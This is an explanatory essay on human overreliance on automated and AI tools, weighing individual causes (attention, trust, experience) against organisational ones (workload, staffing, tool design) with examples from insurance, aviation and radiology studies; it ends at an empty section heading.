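# Overreliance on automated tools: individual and organisational causes and remedies

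## What overreliance is, and what counts as an individual or an organisational cause

Overreliance on automated tools means accepting a tool's output, or failing to act because the tool gave no alert, when a check was feasible and worth the effort. Psychologists were studying it in cockpit experiments in the 1990s, and it now matters to anyone who approves work prepared by software, including doctors, benefit officials, lawyers and programmers. Some explanations focus on a person's attention, trust, skill or temperament, while others focus on the job's caseload, staffing and consequences for working slowly.

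In a hypothetical case, a claims officer at a home insurer reviews claims that a software tool has already recommended paying or refusing. The tool recommends refusing a claim for a burst pipe on the ground that the policy lapsed in March. In fact, the customer had renewed by bank transfer, but the record never reached the tool. The payment ledger shows the renewal, and checking it in another program would take two minutes. The officer approves the refusal without opening the ledger, and the customer gets a refusal letter.

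The officer is a *reviewer*, a person whose job includes checking a tool's output before it takes effect, whatever the job title. Opening the ledger would have been a *check*, which means comparing the output with evidence that does not come from the tool. Rereading the tool's stated reason for the refusal would not count, because the reason and the refusal both result from the same missing record. Paying the claim against the recommendation would have been an *override*. Instead, she made a *commission error* by following wrong advice. Suppose the next claim comes with a photograph of a ceiling that another customer sent in last year. The tool usually flags reused photographs but misses this one, and she pays. This is an *omission error*, a problem missed because the tool did not flag it. A colleague who reworks every sum the tool gets right has the opposite fault, *underreliance*, which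 wastes time and can introduce new mistakes.

Two tendencies lead to these errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to use a tool's output in place of one's own search for evidence. *Automation complacency* is monitoring a tool less than the situation requires. Researchers use these terms differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attribute errors from both incorrect and missing advice to automation bias and treat inadequate monitoring as one of its symptoms. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on the two tendencies together because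 earlier work had usually kept them apart. Because usage varies, readers comparing studies should check what participants did before relying on the label.

### What overreliance is not

Overreliance is different from heavy use. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished use, the voluntary switching on or off of automation, from misuse, their term for overreliance, and disuse, their term for underreliance. They used abuse to describe designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effects on the people who operate the automation, and they held that abuse can promote misuse. The idea that someone other than the user might cause overreliance therefore dates from early in the field.

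Overreliance is a behaviour, not a state of mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction, treating trust as an attitude that only partly governs overreliance, since people also rely on a tool to save time or lighten their load. The claims officer may think poorly of the tool and still approve its refusal because forty more claims are waiting. The paper also describes overreliance as typically unintentional and as growing out of misaligned trust or expectations, which would exclude her. The definition at the head of this section includes her, because making misplaced trust part of the meaning would partly settle the question of causes before anyone had looked at a workplace.

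Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" only for single failures of judgement, and "overdependence" for a pattern in which a person substitutes the tool for their own judgement and learning over time. Either can occur without the other, and both can erode skills. For example, an officer can forget how to read a policy schedule even if every recommendation she accepted was right.

Finally, accepting a wrong output is bad luck rather than overreliance if a check was impossible or not worth the effort. The officer could not have checked the claim if the ledger had been offline all day, and would not reasonably have checked a £30 claim that only a site visit could settle. After the harm, the missing check looks obvious, so such cases are easily mistaken for overreliance. Counts of incidents have the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI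 Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for whether people had relied on a system without adequate verification. Such a collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it omits the far larger number of occasions when somebody was right to skip a check.

The same problem affects the word "complacency". To say that an operator watched too little, we need a standard for how much watching the job required. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, and people working with constantly reliable automation looked in a way that carried a higher penalty.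 Without such a standard, the word mostly conveys disapproval. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this complaint in 2000, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, arguing that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be a fault in the system's design.

### Worth its cost to whom?

Whether a check is worth the time it takes depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose one in fifty of a tool's refusals is wrong, and each wrong refusal leaves the customer £5,000 short. Each unchecked refusal then costs customers £100 on average, while a check takes two minutes of an officer's time, so for customers the check is clearly worth making. The employer pays for those two minutes and saves £5,000 whenever a wrong refusal goes uncontested, though complaints, regulatory action and lost custom may outweigh that saving. The officer loses two minutes she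 could have spent meeting her daily target, and gains nothing unless somebody audits her. Someone who cares only about accuracy would ask whether checking removes more errors than it introduces, and would also have to consider that it takes two minutes away from another file.

The same click can be overreliance from the customer's point of view and a sensible use of time from the officer's, and more data would not resolve the disagreement. Laboratory studies that score people on accuracy alone don't measure this difference, and their results apply to a workplace only to the extent that workers there also have a reason to care about accuracy. When the worker's interests differ from the customer's, the employer has usually contributed to the difference through the targets it sets and its choice of what to audit.

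### The person approach and the system approach

People disagreed about the causes of error before these automated tools existed. In *Human error*, a short BMJ article, James Reason (2000) described two ways of looking at mistakes in hazardous work. Under the *person approach*, errors come from forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or poor motivation among front-line staff, such as nurses and surgeons. The remedies are therefore aimed at individuals, and include posters, more procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of litigation. Under the *system approach*, people are fallible everywhere, and errors result from the conditions in which they work. The remedy is to change those conditions and build defences that catch the errors that still occur.

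Reason divided the causes of an accident into active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or system, such as the click in the insurance case. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they may lie dormant for years. They produce local pressures such as understaffing, fatigue and inexperience, and also lasting weaknesses such as alarms nobody can trust. In the insurance case, the daily target and the decision to keep the ledger in a separate program are both latent conditions. Reason pictured each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move, and harm gets through when the holes line up. A reviewer is one of these imperfect defences, but firms that install a tool and name a reviewer often behave as if the reviewer will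 catch every error.

Reason argued against the person approach on the grounds that good people make some of the worst mistakes and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He also cited a figure from aircraft maintenance, where investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. This is limited evidence about causes, because the investigators were judging blame, and a blameless lapse can still come from a wandering mind. Reason acknowledged that blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, suits managers and, in Britain at least, is legally convenient. He also wrote in an earlier book chapter, *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), that people differ widely and consistently in how prone they are to everyday slips.

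### Two tests for a cause

Reason's approaches are policies for dealing with error in general. Explaining what caused a particular unchecked approval requires narrower definitions. An *individual cause* is a feature of the person that would lead them to overrely on a tool under ordinary working conditions. An *organisational cause* is a feature of the work, set by the employer or the system around it, that would lead most competent people to overrely on a tool.

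The *substitution test* is relevant to the second definition. An investigator considers whether someone in the same line of work, with similar qualifications and experience, would have done the same when facing events as they looked at the time. If that person probably would have, blaming the individual only hides faults in the system. Reason took the test from Neil Johnston, who devised it for judging blame after accidents. Reason also suggested asking real colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same kind of error. English hospitals officially use a version of the test, which opens NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025), a questionnaire for the rare cases where an inquiry into a patient safety incident raises concerns about one member of staff.

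The *changed-conditions test* is whether the same officer would have opened the ledger if the job had allowed more time or offered different rewards. The change must be one that an employer could realistically make, because anyone would check a claim if given a whole day for it, and knowing that doesn't help identify the cause.

Neither test is enough alone, and the combinations are informative.

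| Another competent person would also have accepted the output | The same person would have checked under changed conditions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Organisational |
| No | No | Individual |
| No | Yes | Both: the conditions tripped a person more easily affected by them than most |
| Yes | No | A limit of attention that most people share, or a tool that hides its errors |

The bottom row would count as an organisational cause under the substitution test alone. If nearly everyone stops looking closely at a tool that has been right for months, a colleague would have missed the error too, even though the employer may not have set a bad target or cut staff.

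Both tests require someone to guess about something that did not happen. In *Just culture*, Sidney Dekker argues that the critical question about culpability is who gets to draw the line, since several accounts of one incident are always possible. Causes depend less on convention than blame does, but it still matters who judges them. A manager who asks whether another officer would have opened the ledger has an interest in hearing yes. NHS England partly guards against this by requiring a member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team to use its questionnaire together.

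### Three hard cases

A reviewer in the fourteenth hour of a double shift approves a wrong refusal. Most people would be just as inattentive by then, and he would have caught the error in the morning, so both tests indicate an organisational cause. Reason lists fatigue and understaffing among the conditions that management decisions create. But fatigue is also a state of the person, so the classification depends on why he was tired. If he worked the first shift for a different employer and told nobody, the insurer's rota did not cause his fatigue. If he volunteered for the double shift because his basic pay does not cover the rent, the answer depends on how far back one traces the cause.

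The case of an untrained recruit is harder to classify. She fails the substitution test, because an experienced colleague would have known that the tool misses bank transfers. Reason discusses a similar case, the technician whose miswiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster of 1988. He was hardworking and keen to do the job well, but he had largely taught himself, and nobody had trained or supervised him properly. Reason judged that the technician failed the test but that the fault lay with the system. His scheme therefore follows a failed test with a question about deficiencies in training, selection or experience. NHS England likewise asks, after a failed test, whether the person received the same training as peers and whether supervision was in line with expected practice. The result of the test also depends on who is substituted, since the recruit would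 pass if she were compared with another untrained recruit. The changed-conditions test, too, has to count training among the conditions, because a week's training would have helped her, while more time or a bonus would not.

The third reviewer is careless. He has approved everything for years, despite a light caseload, and his manager knows. He would not have checked at any realistic pace or rate of pay, though another officer would have. On the definitions above, the cause of his overreliance is individual. The firm's decision to keep him does not change that, because it would not make most competent people careless. It does explain why his carelessness still affects customers, since the firm knew about it and added no safeguard. Although Reason emphasised systems, he thought that colleagues usually know who habitually bends the rules, and that watching them get away with it damages morale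 and the credibility of discipline. If the other officers conclude that approving everything is safe and quick, and start doing it too, his individual trait has become a condition of the work.

### The maker of the tool

Some causes come from neither the worker nor the employer. Suppose the insurer's tool opens each claim with "approve" already highlighted, requires a written reason for any override, and doesn't show that its payment data are incomplete. The software company that sold the tool made those choices, and the insurer may be unable to change them.

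Kahn and colleagues work with three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Their user-level case is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system whose abilities many drivers have overestimated. In the first fatal American crash, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts. For design, they compare Airbus, whose aircraft set hard limits on what a pilot can do, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the limits. For organisation, they compare two American services with very similar missile-defence systems. The Army ran its Patriot batteries in automatic mode by default and trained crews by rote. In 2003 Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of them fatal, with three deaths in all. In some of these incidents, a human operator had confirmed the system's wrong identification. The Navy had several qualified sailors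 identify each aircraft on its AEGIS system and taught them that parts of the system might fail. Even so, in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although Kahn and colleagues say AEGIS had identified it correctly.

The levels overlap even in the examples. American safety regulators found that Autopilot's design was not sufficient to keep drivers engaged, so the case used to illustrate the user level is also a design case. A larger problem is that the scheme leaves out time limits, workload and stress, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge can worsen or reduce automation bias but place outside the scope of their brief. Ibrahim and colleagues, who sort causes into model, system and user, put shortage of time under the user, as a limit on human cognition. If an employer gave an officer two hundred claims to clear by five o'clock, her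 shortage of time would fall outside the first scheme, and the second would class it as a user cause even though her employer set the workload.

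## The case for individual causes: attention, trust, experience and temperament

Two officers at the same insurer can have the same tool, files and daily target, yet one may approve far more wrong refusals than the other. The case for individual causes is that people who use the same tool for the same task differ in how often they accept wrong output, and that these differences vary with skill or with stable traits, such as a trusting temperament. On this view, the person explains the error, so employers who want fewer errors should choose or train their reviewers better.

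Experiments leave little doubt that people differ in how much they over-rely on automated tools. The evidence linking these differences to professional experience is fairly good, but the evidence linking them to temperament is rather weak. The case for individual causes also assumes that whatever makes some reviewers err more than others is what makes reviewers err at all.

### The 1999 flight experiment

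Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that Aviation Today called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. Steering took most of their attention because they had to constantly follow a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

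Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen.

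Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (about 3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the instruments in front of them were correct. The aid still improved performance overall, because it helped on the 88 events it got right. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84.

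The aided students varied more than chance alone would explain. Of the 39 in the analysis, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all of them. If every student had had the same 65% probability of following each wrong instruction, about three would have followed all six. Only four or five would have followed two or fewer, but ten did. So some students were readier than others to follow the aid, at least on that day. A single session can't show whether they would do the same next week or with another tool, because a student who decided in the first few minutes to obey the aid would have the same results as one who habitually obeys machines.

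The difference between the two groups is better evidence about causes than the variation within one of them. The students without the aid monitored the same gauges and did the same steering, and they missed almost nothing. Skitka concluded that the missed events came from working with an aid rather than from a general tendency to complacency. If the students had simply been careless, the unaided group would have been careless too.

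Skitka also looked for beliefs associated with the errors. After the flights, the students rated how far the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Their ratings correlated at 0.66 with following wrong instructions and at 0.44 with missing unannounced events, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These are high figures for a questionnaire, but students who had just followed an aid for more than an hour would have found it hard to deny giving it some responsibility.

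Excessive trust does not explain the results in any simple way either. On average, the aided students thought that the aid announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. They followed the aid even though they underrated it. According to the correlations in Skitka's table, students who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, although she describes the opposite relationship in her commentary. The correlation in the table does not necessarily mean that doubt made students careful, because those who compared the aid with the gauges would have caught more of its mistakes and rated it lower as a result.

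Aviation Today, which interviewed Skitka about the experiment, listed several reasons why people in general might defer to a computer. They like mental short cuts, make less effort when they share a task, and tend to obey anything that looks like an authority. The article mentioned only at the end, as a subject for further research, that some people may be innately more vigilant than others.

### Temperament and trust

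To show that a trait causes overreliance, a researcher would measure the trait first and then see whether it predicts what the same people do later, preferably with a different tool. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this purpose in 1993, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. "Complacency potential" is a person's tendency to watch automation too little across many situations. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how the scale was built before offering a replacement.

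The 1993 team began with 100 statements about automation, and four readers who knew the research on complacency cut them to 16. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from one to five, including one that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. The team then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike, and named the four resulting groups confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

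Merritt and colleagues found several weaknesses in the scale. The factor analysis used only 139 people, a small sample for the purpose, and many later researchers ignored the four groups of statements and combined all the answers into one score. Some statements concerned dated technology, such as video recorders and library card catalogues. The original publication printed only 12 of the 16 statements, and Merritt and colleagues could not obtain the other four. More fundamentally, the scale mostly measures whether people trust automation and think it reliable, and an officer who trusts cash machines may still check the payment ledger. Researchers have since come to see complacency as a matter of where people direct their attention when they are busy.

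Merritt and colleagues gave the replacement questionnaire to 500 online workers and kept 475 responses after removing careless and extreme ones. Its ten statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and one about monitoring the automation.

To be valid, such a scale should produce scores that relate to those on similar questionnaires without merely repeating them, and that predict something that matters. The workload statements correlated moderately with the 1993 scale, but the monitoring statements did not, so the monitoring half was at least measuring something new. To test prediction, Merritt and colleagues described situations with automation, heavy workload and varying risk, and asked respondents how often they would check the automated system. Only the monitoring statements predicted the answers. The correlation was 0.42 in absolute value, which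 means they accounted for about 18% of the variation in answers (0.42 squared).

The study measured the outcome with more questions in the same online survey, so the result is less useful than if it had measured behaviour. Someone who has just agreed that automation needs watching will probably say, a few minutes later, that they would watch it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledged that recording people's eye movements would give stronger evidence.

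What people say about checking also may not predict what they do. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting display showed a false engine fire message. The pilots had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators of fire were available, but almost all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They would presumably have scored well on a questionnaire about attitudes to monitoring.

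*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants, reports the same mismatch among doctors. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues on chest X-rays, radiologists rated AI advice lower in quality but still relied on it.

Findings differ on how a general disposition to trust relates to reliance. Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists and found that trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in their reliance on a tool, including both justified and unjustified reliance. A general disposition to trust increased reliance only indirectly, by raising trust in the particular system. Klingbeil and colleagues had 319 people play a game for money in which they received advice on whether to cooperate with another player. Trust in the situation at hand was associated with following the advice more, but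 a general propensity to trust was associated with following it less. Because the two studies differ on this trait, it is not yet much use for choosing reviewers.

Other personal characteristics in Romeo and Conti's review look more promising, though the evidence for each comes from one or two experiments. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more than others from designs that forced them to think before accepting advice. Among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, women followed wrong advice less often than men, and age made no difference. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 people an aircraft-identification task and found that those who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most had the best balance. An employer who recruited reviewers for being "comfortable with AI" might therefore select people with moderate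 knowledge, who rely on it too much.

Some evidence counts against the idea of a stable tendency to overrely on automation. Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers and found no automation bias. The officers followed recommendations that agreed with their own judgement. An officer who does this will look gullible on one file and sceptical on the next, depending on what they already believed. Kupfer and colleagues, however, studied people choosing job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard and found large differences in how thoroughly participants checked under identical conditions. In 2023, thirty years after the first complacency scale, they recommended research into individual differences.

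### Experience

The evidence on professional experience is better, and much of it comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave some wrong suggestions to 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a category that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the supposed product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

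| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The gap was about 23 points smaller among the most experienced radiologists than among the least experienced, but it was still about 37 points. If inexperience were the whole explanation, the last row should have shown little or no gap. The figures don't measure the harm from using a tool, since the correct suggestions probably helped some readers reach their 80%. They also come from an experiment in which the first ten suggestions were correct and 30% of the later ones were wrong.

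AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a news report on the experiment, adds that the inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings. They were also much more likely to follow a suggestion that wrongly raised suspicion. However, according to Romeo and Conti, omission errors were about equally common at all levels of experience.

Most later experiments also found that experience protects people, and some found a stronger effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced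 readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only nine readers, though, one expert who tended to disregard the AI could account for much of the result.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found a similar divide within a few years of training. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents, who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging, kept their accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong.

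Experience does not always protect against overreliance. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study of mammography with 92 radiologists, found that errors did not differ significantly with experience of reading mammograms or using AI. In aviation, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than less experienced ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

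It is also unclear what an effect of experience tells us about the person. A reader who can't interpret a difficult mammogram has no independent evidence to weigh against the AI's suggestion, so accepting it may reflect a lack of skill at the task rather than a tendency to defer to machines. The residents' results provide some evidence for this. Even when the AI was right, the early-stage group gave the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* raises the possibility that part of their difficulty was a skill gap unrelated to AI. On the definition used here, accepting a suggestion is overreliance only if the person could feasibly have checked it, and a beginner may not have been able to. Experience also depends partly on the organisation, because hospitals decide who gets a rotation in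 breast imaging and when, just as the insurer decides whether its recruit learns about bank transfers.

Agreement with a tool can also result from quite different behaviour. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, some said that the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and a similar share said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence rating, trust was the main reason. A resident who checks the image again and one who simply defers to the AI may end up with the same rating, so experiments that count only agreement with wrong advice can't distinguish between them.

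### The attentional model

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, offers an explanation of how competent people miss things they could easily have seen. In their model, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, in which attention moves away from the evidence behind an automated task.

The process starts with a potential for complacency. This depends partly on the person, including their attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability, and partly on the tool, since people relax more with one that has worked reliably and consistently. The potential takes effect only when other tasks compete for attention (see the next section). The person then shifts attention from the work the tool seems to be handling to the work only they can do.

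Attention can fail in two ways. The operator may check the raw information less often, as when a claims officer leaves the ledger closed, or may look at it without taking it in and so miss a contradiction on the screen. With a monitoring tool, the likely result is an omission error. With a tool that gives advice, the operator may make a commission error by acting before looking for other evidence, or by seeing that evidence and giving it too little weight.

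Because the tool is usually right, a feedback loop develops. With each uneventful day, operators learn that watching was unnecessary, and the potential for complacency grows. Noticing a failure lowers their trust and brings their attention back, but when failures are rare, uneventful days far outnumber the days when they notice one.

The loop may help to explain why experience protected radiologists in most experiments but not pilots. A radiologist with twenty years of mammograms has practised the task without help, while a pilot with thousands of hours in an automated cockpit has also spent those hours seeing the automation work. Experience of the task should make checking easier, but experience of a reliable tool should make it seem less necessary. The same person often has both kinds of experience, and studies that only count years can't separate their effects.

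Studies of eye movements support the central step of the model. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Other researchers moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem, so operators can apparently fail to monitor a display even when it is right in front of them.

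Although this process happens inside a person, it belongs with the limits of attention that most people share, because it affects experts and novices alike and grows stronger as the tool gets more reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey treat differences between people as only one influence among several, alongside the situation and the design of the automation.

### Whether complacency explains anything

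In 2003, Moray developed the criticism that he and Inagaki had made of the word "complacency". He used the term *eutactic* monitoring for the ideal behaviour, which is to sample each source of information as often as its importance and rate of change warrant. Someone who samples less often than this is complacent, while someone who samples more often is sceptical and wastes attention that other tasks need.

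An operator who monitors ideally will still miss some faults. In the 1999 simulator, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Suppose an operator has so much else to do that the best policy is to glance briefly at the gauge every 30 seconds. Even if they follow it perfectly, they will miss two out of three of these faults. Looking every ten seconds would catch them all, but if faults are rare enough, the extra glances would harm the operator's other work more than they helped. An investigator therefore can't conclude from a missed fault that the operator watched too little. Merritt and colleagues similarly call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only after an error has occurred.

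The objection is much weaker against the 1999 experiment than against a typical accident report. The unaided students caught nearly all the critical events while doing the same steering, so catching them was possible. The aided students also don't seem to have used the attention they saved for something better. Skitka found no significant difference in steering between the groups, and the aided students rated the work as equally difficult and their own effort as equally great. For the wrong instructions, how often the students looked hardly matters, since each instruction directed them to the relevant gauge or waypoint. These results make it hard to defend the missed events as the result of a sensible use of time, although they are not a full calculation of the ideal, like the one the sampling model mentioned earlier provides for another flight simulation.

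Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that seems to explain an error but only renames it. An investigator may attribute a pilot's failure to notice a wrong reading to complacency, then cite that same failure as evidence that the pilot was complacent. No evidence could count against such an explanation, and it fits almost any accident.

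Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the related concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, separately from task performance. Evidence can therefore contradict claims about them. The same defence works for complacency when researchers record eye movements, because the recording can show that a person looked at a gauge too seldom even when the tool made no mistakes and no error followed. The attentional model also predicts that people with only one task will not become complacent in the same way, which an experiment could contradict.

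This answers Dekker and Hollnagel for research on attention. It helps much less with accident reports, which usually have no record of what the pilot looked at or calculation of what he should have looked at. It also gives little support for treating complacency as part of a person's character. If a recording shows that the claims officer glanced at the payment record on two files out of fifty, we have learned something definite about how the wrong refusal got through. To call her a complacent person, we would also need to know that she behaves this way in other jobs and with other tools, which we can't yet learn from the existing questionnaires.

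## Workload, staffing and workflow: when there is no time or occasion to check

Even an attentive and sceptical reviewer needs time to check. Suppose an insurer has five reviewers, each with 360 working minutes a day, and a proper check of a file takes 12 minutes. Together they have 1,800 minutes, enough for 150 files. If the tool sends them 400 files a day, they must leave 250 of them (62.5%) without a proper check.

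More generally, if R reviewers have M minutes each, the tool sends N files and each check takes c minutes, the share that must go unchecked is 1 − RM/(Nc), whenever that is above zero. Doubling the tool's output to 800 files would raise the share to about 81%. To check all 400 files, the insurer would need 4,800 minutes of reviewers' time a day, or 14 reviewers instead of five. Letting files wait would not help, because the backlog would grow by 250 a day.

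The reviewers still have to decide how to use their 1,800 minutes. If 2% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, there are eight errors a day, and a full check of 150 files picked at random will find three of them on average. If the reviewers instead divide their time evenly among all the files, each file gets four and a half minutes. This finds more errors only if the shorter check catches more than 37.5% of them. It may do so when most errors are visible on the first page, but it will catch none when the proof is in a document that takes ten minutes to obtain.

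The team could not have checked every file, and only the employer could have changed that, by hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer files. An investigator who starts from one harmed customer can miss this. Each of the 250 unchecked approvals looks like overreliance when considered alone, because the reviewer could have spent 12 minutes on that file, though she would have had to neglect another file to do so.

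### Monitoring a tool alongside other work

Many reviewers also have other duties. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on the effect of such duties, using a desktop flight simulation. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

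The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

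The second result matters most for explaining the causes. People who monitored well when they had nothing else to do monitored poorly when they also had to steer and manage fuel, so their failures can't be put down to a lack of ability. The decline also appeared within a single half-hour session, too soon for anyone to have lost a skill through disuse.

Moray's objection to the word "complacency" applies here too, since someone with three tasks should look at each of them less often than someone with one. But the people with the variable routine had the same steering and fuel tasks and still caught more failures, so it was possible to catch failures despite the extra work. That work seems to have made people limit their checking, and a routine that always behaved the same way was an obvious one to check less.

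A pilot can't hand the steering to someone else, but many office employers have more choice about what else their staff do while checking. An insurer that has its claims officers answer the telephone while they review files has chosen conditions closer to the three-task simulation than to the one in which people caught nearly everything.

### Time pressure

Experiments have not consistently shown that people rely more on a tool when they are in a hurry. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. Participants judged each image first without AI and then, two weeks later,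 with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of the 280 assessments done under the time pressure of a countdown and in 19 of the 280 done without it.

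The countdown seemed to make people follow the AI more closely. The experimenters divided the distance a participant moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance that still separated them from the AI's estimate. Someone who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5, and someone who adopted the AI's figure would score 1. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the 38 harmful cases, the final estimates missed the true figure by an average of 19 percentage points without time pressure and 28 with it, though 19 cases in each condition are too few for a firm conclusion.

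The 7% figure greatly understates how often participants gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong, because its denominator includes all the assessments in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. However, nobody made a second estimate without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may not have been due to it. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross the 25% line on their own.

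Relying more on the tool when hurried may also be sensible. Participants missed the true figure by an average of 12.2 points with the AI and the countdown, compared with 13.6 points with neither. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could reasonably conclude that its hurried staff should use the AI.

Earlier research on time pressure is also inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which time limits increased dependence on automation, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less when time was critical. One possible reason is that reading a tool's advice also takes time, so a hurried person would follow the advice when reading it is quicker than doing the task, but skip it when a glance at the evidence is enough.

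A countdown also differs from a real workload. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the volume of specimens they have to assess, not from a time limit on each one. A countdown gives everyone the same few seconds per image, whereas a pathologist with many specimens can save time on one and spend it on another. The tool's answer is then a tempting way to decide which ones to skip.

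### Seeing the tool's answer first

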